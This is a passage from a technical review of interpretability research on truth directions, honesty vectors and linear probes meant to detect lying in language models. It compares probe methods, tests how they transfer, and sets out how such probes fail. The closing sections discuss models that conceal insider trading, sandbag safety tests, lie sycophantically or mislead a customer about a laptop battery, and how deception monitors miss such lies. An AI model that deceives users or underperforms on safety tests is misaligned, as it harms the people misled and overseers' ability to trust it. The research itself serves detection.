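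The autoencoders for Llama were trained on the base model, but the experiment used the instruction-tuned version. It is therefore less certain what individual features mean, including one at layer 16 that was active almost only under truthful prompts.

### When a probe finds someone else's opinion

Computing the truth helps a model follow an instruction to lie, since it must avoid saying what is true. But a simulated character may have a different opinion, and a direction that looks like truth could be tracking what that character thinks. This is a particular worry for CCS because a character's opinions can also satisfy the method's consistency rule.

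Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the rule is even weaker than this. Take any yes-or-no property h of the questions, such as whether the text contains the word "banana". Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h, p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two probabilities are 1 and 0 when h is 1, and 0 and 1 when h is 0. In both cases they add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero. A perfect banana detector therefore achieves the same loss as a perfect truth detector.

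A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Wherever a probe's classification differs from the one we want, we replace each probability in the pair with one minus its value. A pair with 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the classification. The consistency term stays at 0.01, but the confidence term in the original loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a corrected loss that has the same value before and after the replacement.

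The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe on real activations can express them or that training would find them. So the researchers tested whether training finds such probes in practice, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested CCS on prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. A random half of the prompts had "Banana" added to the end, and the rest had "Shed". CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of its 50 training runs learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In the next experiment, the prompts included a character's randomly chosen opinion of the review, as in "Alice thinks it is positive". CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's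 sentiment. Logistic regression trained on the sentiment labels still worked well.

A probe can predict Alice's opinion without representing anyone's beliefs. In each contrast pair, one text ends with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative", so exactly one repeats the word attributed to Alice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a feature for whether the two words match would explain their result equally well. Their prompt also states that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, so the direction might track what the speaker should say next.

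Another of their experiments avoided the repeated word. In the prompt's examples, Alice classified topics correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. This is better evidence that a probe can follow a character. But the other unsupervised methods remained accurate, and a later team failed to reproduce the effect on three models.

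Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a fix in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Their method groups similar pairs, then subtracts separate averages within each group, whereas ordinary CCS normalises the whole dataset at once. If one group contains the texts where Alice says "positive" and another those where she says "negative", this removes the effect of her opinion. To avoid also grouping by truth, they cluster the pairs by the average of their two activations, in which the difference between the true and false answers should largely cancel.

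The accuracies below are for classifying the reviews correctly with Mistral-7B. The third row uses principal component analysis in place of the CCS loss.

| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Principal component with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

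Subtracting each group's average helps, but the problem it addresses was milder here. Most of the CCS probes scored near chance when Alice's opinion was present, and only a few tracked her opinion. Alice's opinions were also random, whereas a real speaker's opinions usually correlate with the truth, so subtracting the averages would remove some of the truth signal too.

Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish the model's knowledge from that of a simulated character. They support this with a prompt about a careful Professor Smith who avoids common myths. The prompt raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.66 to 0.76 on a set of true and false claims, and cluster normalisation made almost no difference to either figure. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with or without the prompt, so the information was equally available in both cases. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the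 prompt changed the quality of the knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that it made truth more prominent, which matters for a method that doesn't use labels.

### Training on truthful Alice, testing on untruthful Bob

If researchers know what mistakes a character makes, they can check whether a probe's output matches the facts or the character's answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

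The researchers trained probes to predict the correct answers in Alice's contexts and tested them, without refitting, in Bob's. Alice and Bob often give the same answer, so the researchers could test the probes on just the questions where the two differ. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 would mean that a probe still gave Alice's answers, and 0 that it had switched to Bob's.

In the middle layers, most probes kept tracking Alice's answer. In later layers, some tracked the answer the model was about to give instead. To choose a layer without using Bob's data, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest one where the probe's advantage over chance in Alice's contexts was at least 95% of the best layer's. For example, if the best AUROC was 0.90 and chance was 0.50, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88.

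They measured success as the share of the gap that a probe recovered:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers in his own contexts. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, recovering 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The share recovered ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on classifying reviews.

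CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones. Because CCS needs no labels, it can also be trained on all the questions from both characters, but doing so reduced the recovery to 15%. Still, CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers, and its accuracy on Alice was a good predictor of its accuracy on Bob. The supervised probes were better on average but less predictable.

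These are the most encouraging results for truth directions in this group of experiments, because the probes never saw Bob's contexts during training. The models also did more than negate the truth, so a probe couldn't succeed or fail just by changing sign. But Bob is more like someone who is mistaken than someone who lies. Some prompts ask "Does Bob think that" a city is in the northern hemisphere, and there the model's false answer correctly reports what Bob believes.

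Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. When tested on Alice, these probes again failed to track the model's output. They take this as further evidence that the model has knowledge that doesn't depend on the context. It could also mean that the model computes both characters' answers in both contexts. In that case, the stable direction found by the first set of probes might represent "what Alice would say", which in these data is always the truth.

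### Truth as a property of the speaker

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests why a model might connect truth with particular speakers. The model learns from text by many authors, some more reliable than others. If reliable authors share features such as a formal style, the model can group them into a truthful "persona". It can then infer from a prompt which kind of author is likely to be speaking and continue as that kind of author would.

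Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, with questions from TruthfulQA. A probe that read only the question predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65% (F1 combines how many of the target cases a classifier finds with how often its detections are correct). Since the model hadn't yet written an answer, the probe can't have been checking whether a statement was true. It may have been detecting a style, a false assumption in the question, or a question that is hard for Alpaca. The probe beat chance in five of the six largest topic categories, so topic alone probably doesn't explain the result.

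They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automated judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to people. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced these shares to 9.8% and 6.7%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't fully explain the gain. On a different set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Some of what the model learned may therefore have been specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer.

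To control the training data completely, researchers trained small models on arithmetic written by simulated authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some authors were reliable about every operator and others about none. In the other, each author was reliable about different operators. Probes could more easily predict whether the model would answer truthfully in the first version, which had a consistent group of truthful authors to learn.

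This kind of persona signal resembles stance because it describes the speaker rather than the statement. But it measures reliability more than candour. A sincere conspiracy theorist has an untruthful persona in this sense, even though they believe everything they say.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

If a model keeps track of who is speaking, its truth direction might change when the role does. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression to recognise the factual answer and summarised its performance with a margin:

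margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. A question adds 4 to the margin if the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −1, and subtracts 4 if the scores are swapped.

They first told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on basic facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. So a direction trained only on ordinary questions followed the expected answer, much like the later-layer probes in Llama-2.

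Lampinen and colleagues then retrained the classifier on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. This version of the crossed design recommended earlier should remove the compliance signal for that instruction. They applied the new direction to replays of two conversations written by other models or people. In one, an AI talks about being conscious, and in the other, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god.

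The direction still separated right from wrong answers to general science questions, but it reversed for questions about each conversation's topic. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts stayed at 95.0%. The chakra conversation is the clearer evidence, because there is no agreed way to establish the right answer to a question about subjective experience, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

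Choosing an earlier layer wouldn't have avoided the reversal, which was present from about a third of the way through the model, where factual answers first became reliably distinguishable. In Campbell's and Mallen's experiments, by contrast, earlier layers preserved the truth. Lampinen's team read the activation at the answer itself and used much longer contexts, either of which could explain the difference.

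CCS was no more reliable. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance on general facts that it had classified with at least 90% accuracy in an empty context. Its stability in the experiments with Alice and Bob may therefore not extend beyond short prompts that differ by a name.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models may adapt more to context, but the smallest model may just have been worse at following the conversation.

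### Changed belief or changed character?

A truth direction could reverse because the conversation persuaded the model, or because the direction tracks what the current character would assert. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation, role-play. Their best evidence comes from a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the direction reversed repeatedly depending on whose turn it was, which a real change of belief would be unlikely to produce.

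Other results fit this explanation. Replaying someone else's conversation had much the same effect as having one with Gemma. Asking the model to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the direction, so reading false claims isn't enough. A story about a language model gaining consciousness had a larger effect, but still much less than the conversations. But the stories and conversations covered different claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of playing a role.

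The result for the chakra conversation is less clear. When the researchers added a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the direction moved back towards the factual answers but didn't fully recover. The model may still have been partly in its old role, or the conversation's claims may have had some lasting influence on it. The margin on general facts also shrank unexpectedly, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

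Retraining on opposite-day prompts doesn't rule out a compliance signal either. It trains the classifier to ignore one way of reversing the expected answer, but having the model play a mystic reverses it in a different way. If the model represents the two situations differently, the retrained classifier could still rely on a direction for "what this speaker would say".

A stronger test of belief would check whether the false claims from the chakra conversation affect what the model writes afterwards as a different speaker, for example in a medical leaflet. If they do, the model has taken on something more like a belief. If the claims stop when the model stops playing the character, role-play is the better explanation.

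The reversed direction scores the claims about chakras as true whether the model has come to believe them or is only playing a character. If the model believes them, they are honest mistakes, and a lie detector is right not to flag them. If it is only playing a character, they are lies that the detector has missed, because von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by the model's default belief.

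## Comparing the directions by angle, transfer and erasure

Researchers commonly compare two directions by measuring the angle between them, testing how well each one classifies the data used to build the other, or removing one from the activations and seeing what still works. Most published comparisons are between two truth directions rather than between a truth direction and an honesty vector, but they show how easily each method can give misleading results.

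### What each comparison can prove

The cosine treats every entry of the two vectors equally, even entries in which activations hardly vary. Suppose activations have two independent entries with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The dot product is 1 − 9 = −8 and each vector has a squared length of 10, so the cosine is −0.8, close to the −1 of exact opposites. The probes' scores will still usually agree, because both probes give the same weight to the first entry, which has ten times the standard deviation of the second.

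Ying and colleagues correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The formula gives the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it measures how closely they agree in practice. In the example, the numerator is 100 − 9 = 91 and the denominator is 100 + 9 = 109, so the correlation is 0.83.

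A low plain cosine is also weak evidence that two directions are unrelated. Two random vectors with 8,192 entries typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, so even 0.15 is far above chance. Noise can hide a similarity too. If two estimates of the same direction each include an independent noise vector as long as the direction, their cosine will be only about 0.5. Building a direction twice, from separate halves of one dataset, and comparing the two versions shows how high a cosine the noise allows.

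Transfer tests whether a direction found on one dataset separates the classes in another. A high AUROC shows that it does, but the direction could be tracking either truth or compliance if the two coincide in the new data. A low AUROC doesn't show that the datasets have no direction in common, because the probe may have learned a direction other than the shared one. Ying and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overlooked this when they took failed transfer as evidence against a general truth direction.

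To erase a direction v of length 1, we replace each activation x with x − (v·x)v. We then train a new probe on the changed activations. If it works, other directions also carry the information, though the erased direction may have carried some of it too. In the three-vector model with stance and compliance of length 3 and truth of length 2, erasing the honesty vector shrinks the gap between an honest speaker's true and false statements only from 7.2 to 5.8. A new truth probe would still work, even though the honesty vector and the truth direction share the compliance signal.

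### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical statements. The 4,000 ethical statements came from an existing dataset. The other kinds had about 1,200 examples each, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote and the researchers filtered by hand.

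They also built two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a biography of an expert who preferred a different answer. The model switched to the expert's answer on 8.5% of questions, and they counted each switch as a lie. The honest example in each pair has the same question and biography, but the expert prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both examples, but only the lie contradicts its belief.

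The *expectation-inverted* set puts true and false statements after the dishonest prompt that Zou and colleagues used for their honesty vector. Because the user has asked for falsehoods, the researchers label a true statement as a lie and a false one as honest. This set corresponds to the "lie" rows of the Paris table, with compliance as the label.

Logistic regression probes at layer 33, using the average activation over each statement's tokens, scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's data, but they scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies.

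### What 0.55 means on the reversed set

A pure truth probe would score 0 on the reversed set, because it would rank every true statement above every false one, the opposite of the order in the labels. A pure compliance probe would score 1. A pure stance probe would score 0.5, since every statement comes after the same instruction.

A probe that perfectly tracked factual truth would have scored far below the AUROC of 0.55 that Ying and colleagues treat as a failure to detect lying. The result suggests that the probes track neither truth nor compliance reliably here. If their scores are normally distributed, 0.55 means that false statements score only 0.18 standard deviations higher on average. In the three-vector model, this would happen if truth and compliance almost cancelled out. The dishonest prompt might instead change the activations so much that the direction picks up little of either.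 We can't tell which explanation is right from the AUROC alone.

In the reverse test, a probe trained on the reversed set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe for factual falsehood would have scored 0, and a compliance probe should have scored close to 1, assuming that the model treats a neutral prompt much like an instruction to be honest. So this probe seems to have learned falsehood more than compliance.

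The three-vector model doesn't explain both figures. For directions built from differences of averages, it predicts that both scores will be above 0.5 if the compliance vector is longer than the truth vector, and below 0.5 if it is shorter. The probes here were logistic regressions, which also depend on noise in the activations, and the dishonest prompt may do more than reverse one signal. The balance between truth and compliance also varies by task. Von Klinski and colleagues found that truth probes in Llama 3.3 70B followed compliance almost completely when the model was given a formatting rule instead of an instruction to lie.

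### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer so well

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including one that transferred almost perfectly (definitional to empirical, 0.99) and one that barely transferred (sycophantic to definitional, 0.60). The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and the thousands of nearly constant dimensions added noise to the plain cosine.

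Ying and colleagues leave the near-perfect fit for future theory, but there is a fairly simple explanation. A probe trained on the test domain classifies it almost perfectly, so a second probe whose scores correlate with the first will also correlate with the labels. Suppose the classes are equal in size and the second probe's scores are normally distributed, with averages d standard deviations apart. Its correlation with the labels and its AUROC are then

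r = d / √(d² + 4)

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d is 1, the correlation is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. When d is 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92. The relationship is close to a straight line, AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.58r.

The high R² is therefore good evidence that the plain cosine is a poor measure, but weaker evidence about how a model represents truth. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on labels from the test domain, and anyone with those labels could measure transfer directly.

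### Does joint training find a general truth direction?

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside the specific ones, even though training on one domain doesn't find it.

In the joint training data, statements labeled "honest" are true in the ordinary set and false in the reversed set, so a probe for factual truth can't do well on both. A probe that does must use something closer to compliance, such as whether the statement is what the user asked for. "Truth direction" is therefore a misleading name for the general direction, though it may still be useful for detecting some kinds of deception.

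Joint training can also succeed without any shared direction. Suppose that in one dataset true statements differ from false ones only in the first entry, and in another only in the second. The direction (1, 1) classifies both datasets perfectly, but it is the sum of two unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility. They define a truth direction only by what it can classify, so the sum counts as a general direction, but we would learn little from it about whether the model has a single concept of truth.

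### What survives erasure

In their first erasure experiment, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. Doing this on all domains together produced five perpendicular directions that worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about concealing insider trading. After removing these five directions and others that only some domains shared, the researchers trained probes on each domain alone. The new directions still classified their own domain well but were close to chance on the others.

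These leftover directions may not represent truth. Gemini wrote the false statements by negating or altering true ones, which could leave differences in wording specific to one dataset. The researchers acknowledge that their data may contain such differences.

The second experiment used LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. The researchers erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes for the others. Accuracy on the erased kind fell to chance, as LEACE is designed to ensure, while the other probes still classified their own data perfectly. Before the erasure, probes for the five kinds had transferred well to one another. Good transfer between two kinds of truth therefore doesn't mean that they rely on exactly the same directions.

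After the erasure, the retrained probes still transferred to some domains but failed on others, which suggests that some directions work in several domains but not all. The researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these transfer scores and found that the most important subspaces covered three to six domains. This range depends on the model's assumptions, including a penalty that favours explanations with few subspaces.

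### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect answers, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering at layer 15 changed this difference by +0.05 on average for domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction. If these are natural logarithms, the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one rose by about 5% with the domain-specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and minimal when it favoured the wrong one, so steering changed the model's confidence more than it corrected mistakes.

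The specific directions that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. It came from factual and sycophancy data without the reversed set, so the reversed labels can't explain its failure. The researchers suggest that it mixed factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. They recommend general directions for monitoring and specific ones for steering. This is a reasonable working rule, but the effects are small and come from one model, one layer and one steering strength.

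### Sycophancy in base and chat models

The sycophancy results depend partly on post-training, which turns a base model that continues text into a chat model. Ying and colleagues trained probes on every kind of truth except the ethical one and tested them on sycophantic lying. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions were also more similar in the base models. In two Qwen models, this difference in similarity appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights.

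They suggest that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods, and that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The figures support the first suggestion, at least for Llama, but don't establish the second, because post-training could make a model more agreeable and separately change how well a probe transfers.

Other studies report different relationships between sycophancy and truth directions. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares a sycophancy direction in Gemma 3 with the truthful direction of Li and colleagues. The average cosine between the two probes for each attention head was −0.22, and about a third of the 32 most useful heads were the same for both. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and true-or-false directions. Pandey's sycophancy probes also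 transferred to true and false statements, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

The experiments define sycophancy differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Pandey compares prompts where the user proposes a wrong answer with prompts where the user proposes a correct one. This is also a contrast between true and false, so a truth direction should transfer to it. The Gemma 3 experiment tests whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user challenges it, and Ying and colleagues look at whether the model's answer contradicts its earlier one. None of these figures measures the relationship between truth and sycophancy in general.

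### Directions for correct answers on different tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, rather than whether ready-made statements were true. The seven datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5. The paper calls these pairs near-orthogonal, although their angles can be anywhere between 60 and 90 degrees. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets had a cosine above 0.7, and each transferred well to the other's dataset.

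The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so the plain cosine explained only 35% of the variation. Ying and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the measure, and their results support this. But a better measure wouldn't remove the transfer failures, because Azizian and colleagues measured those directly. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The best linear combination of the six individual probes also did worse, as did a mixture of 16 small neural networks.

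They also trained sparse probes, which use as few entries of the activation as possible, and the probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their entries. This is weaker evidence because several entries can carry the same information, and a sparse probe may keep any one of them. Two probes could therefore use different entries to detect the same thing.

These results are compatible with the success of the jointly trained probe, which was tested only on domains included in its training. When Azizian and colleagues trained a joint probe on all seven tasks, it did only slightly worse than task-specific probes. Adding the seven individual probes together worked about as well, which supports the suspicion that a joint probe can be a sum of separate directions.

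Predicting a model's mistakes is also different from detecting statements it represents as false. A model often answers wrongly because it doesn't know the answer, so these probes may measure confidence, which the model could represent differently when it recalls a fact and when it does arithmetic. Their failures on new tasks are therefore a serious problem for detecting errors, but less direct evidence about truth or lying.

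In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of three datasets: ARC, TruthfulQA, and biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. They subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, in most cases using only 50 questions per direction. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most cosines between directions were below 0.17, and none was above about 0.31. They conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces.

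Their own transfer results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The table shows the accuracy gain in percentage points from choosing answers with a direction instead of by their probability.

| Model | ARC direction on MMLU biology | ARC direction on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA direction on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | +20.4 | +4.8 | +41.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +19.7 | +12.9 | +38.1 |
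| Llama-3.2-1B | +5.0 | +8.6 | +44.9 |

In the Qwen model, all three pairs of directions had cosines between −0.16 and 0.16. Yet the ARC direction gained 20.4 points on biology, nearly as much as the 24.3 it gained on ARC. The biology direction gained nothing. MMLU has only 10 to 30 examples per subject for building a direction, so noise in the biology direction could explain both its poor performance and its low cosine. The large gap between the last two columns is better evidence that TruthfulQA requires something different from ordinary science questions.

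### Does the extraction method matter?

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 study posted on the forum LessWrong, compares eight ways to extract a truth direction from Llama-2-13B-chat, including the difference of means, logistic regression, CCS and LAT. The LAT directions came from correct and incorrect answers, not from instructions to be honest or dishonest. Combining the eight methods with 18 datasets and ten layers gave about 1,500 probes.

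The study measures *recovered accuracy*, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best was a difference-of-means probe at layer 21, which averaged 92.8%. Most methods performed similarly, though those that used labels did somewhat better.

Recovered accuracy makes weak probes look better than they are. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is 90% accurate, a probe with 72% accuracy recovers 80% of that, and random guessing recovers 56%. A commenter asked whether the measure favoured ineffective probes. The study's author, who had not published the best accuracies, replied that they had looked sensible.

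Linear discriminant analysis, the corrected version of mass-mean probing, was the one clear outlier. It did better than the plain difference of means on the dataset it was trained on but worse on others. A researcher from *The Geometry of Truth* reported the same pattern in the comments.

In the earlier example with familiarity, the correction raised accuracy from 84% to 95% because familiarity gave the two entries a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation is −0.8 in a new dataset, the plain direction still gets 84%, but the corrected one falls to about 72%, because subtracting the second entry now adds noise instead of cancelling it. The difference of means is therefore safer when the test data may differ from the training data.

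The choice of contrast can matter far more than the algorithm. Armstrong and colleagues also built a direction by comparing correct answers with no answer. In Gemma-2-2B, using this direction to pick answers to four-choice ARC questions gave 27.6% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the direction built from correct and wrong answers. The first direction mostly reflected whether the prompt contained an answer. An honesty vector could similarly reflect whether the prompt contains an unusual instruction.

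The datasets in the LessWrong study also clustered by source paper, and so by prompt format. A direction may transfer well between two datasets partly because their formats are similar.

### The missing comparison between honesty and truth

No published study appears to report the angle or transfer scores between an honesty vector from paired instructions and a truth direction from labelled statements for the same model and layer. Ying and colleagues include an earlier probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who based their honest and dishonest instructions on those of Zou and colleagues. But Ying and colleagues describe the probe's training data only as "empirical claims", so it is unclear whether their version used paired instructions or truth labels.

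Pandey comes closest, by comparing both kinds of contrast in the same models. One contrast is between instructions to lie and instructions to be honest. The other is between true and false statements. Pandey calls this second contrast "factual lying", and it is an ordinary truth direction in the terms used here. Pandey measured how much each connection between attention heads affected the output under each contrast. The effects for instructed lying, factual lying and sycophancy had correlations of at least 0.97 across 216 connections in Gemma-2-2B, and at least 0.988 in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model.

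This is good evidence that the tasks use some of the same machinery, but the correlation covers only the 216 connections that all three tasks shared, not everything each task uses. Across the full sets of important heads, instructed lying overlapped less with sycophancy than true-or-false judgement did. In Gemma-2-2B, instructed lying shared 6 of the top 15 heads with sycophancy, while true-or-false judgement shared 13.

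The lying prompt also gives the model a wrong answer to assert, while the honest prompt gives it none. Some of the shared machinery could therefore be responding to the wrong answer instead of the instruction to lie.

Shared heads don't imply similar directions either, because a head can write different vectors for different tasks. Pandey found that agreement on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, used many of the same heads as factual judgement. But the cosine between the two directions was below 0.14 in absolute value.

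Ackerman found that fine-tuning a model to give true answers made its activations less aligned with the honesty vector. The model may have learned to answer correctly without using that vector. This evidence is less direct than other measurements because the experiment didn't compare the vector with a truth direction.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares truth directions learned with and without an explicit instruction in the prompt. The cosine similarity between the two kinds was mostly low, while directions learned under differently worded instructions were similar to one another. Adding an instruction can therefore change the direction even when both are learned from truth labels. A fair comparison between a truth direction and an honesty vector would have to use the same prompt format and token position for both.

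The Mahalanobis cosine also depends on the choice of test data. In the three-vector model, with stance and compliance of length 3, truth of length 2 and no other variation, the honesty vector and the truth direction have a plain cosine of 0.59. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 1 on true and false statements from an honest speaker, because compliance makes both scores rise and fall together. It is also 1 on true statements alone under honest and lying instructions. The difference appears only in data with all four combinations of truth and stance, where the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.65. Researchers comparing the two should therefore use all four combinations and report the transfer scores separately for honest and lying contexts.

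## Detecting lies that no instruction asked for

Suppose a language model working as a sales assistant knows that a laptop's battery fails after six months, and a customer asks whether the battery is any good. Nobody has told the model to lie. If it answers "It will last for years", an honesty vector may miss the lie, because the vector may respond to instructions containing words like "lie" or "dishonest". The model could also mislead the customer by answering "It charges fully in 40 minutes". That reply may be true, in which case a truth direction has no false sentence to detect.

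A truth direction can also miss a lie even when the sentence is false, as Ying and colleagues found with sycophantic lying. If the seller's role calls for a reassuring answer, a score that tracks compliance would rate a false reassurance as honest and a frank warning as a lie.

### From instructed pairs to strategic deception

The token-level detector that Zou and colleagues built from their honesty vector separated an honest reply from a dishonest one when the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to. This was an early sign that the vector could transfer. The detector also fired on talk of lying and on hallucinations, which are answers that a model makes up without knowing they are false. Hallucinations aren't lies in the sense used here, because the model doesn't believe the opposite of what it says.

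Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested transfer more systematically by training their instructed-pairs probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and applying it to transcripts in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety test (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 for these tests. The training data contained only simple facts stated after an honest or a deceptive prompt, so these scores are good evidence that the probe learned more than the wording of those prompts.

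The probe's rate of false alarms is less certain. In the original result, it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a cut-off meant to flag only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and matched this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the cut-off from individual tokens pooled across all replies. With the cut-off set from whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

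Pooling tokens across replies gives short replies little weight in setting the cut-off. Suppose 98 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, while two have ten tokens each and high scores. Those 20 tokens are 0.1% of the total, so a cut-off that 1% of tokens exceed can flag both short replies, which are 2% of the replies. The lower catch rate after the correction implies that the original cut-off flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a cut-off.

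### The lie or the situation that invites it

A probe could do well on such tests by detecting situations in which a speaker would probably deceive, without detecting the lie itself. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested instructed-pairs probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two datasets that help to distinguish detecting the situation from detecting the lie.

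In the first, AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions of a scenario have the same question and answer and differ only in the background given in the prompt. For instance, "The brakes are fine" could follow a description of good brakes or of faulty ones. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95, and the best reached 0.992. In the second, Roleplaying, a character has a reason to lie, and the same prompt precedes an honest answer in one version and a lie in the other. The best probe scored only 0.706. A probe that responded only to the situation would score 0.5 on Roleplaying, so these probes seem to rely on the situation much more than on the answer.

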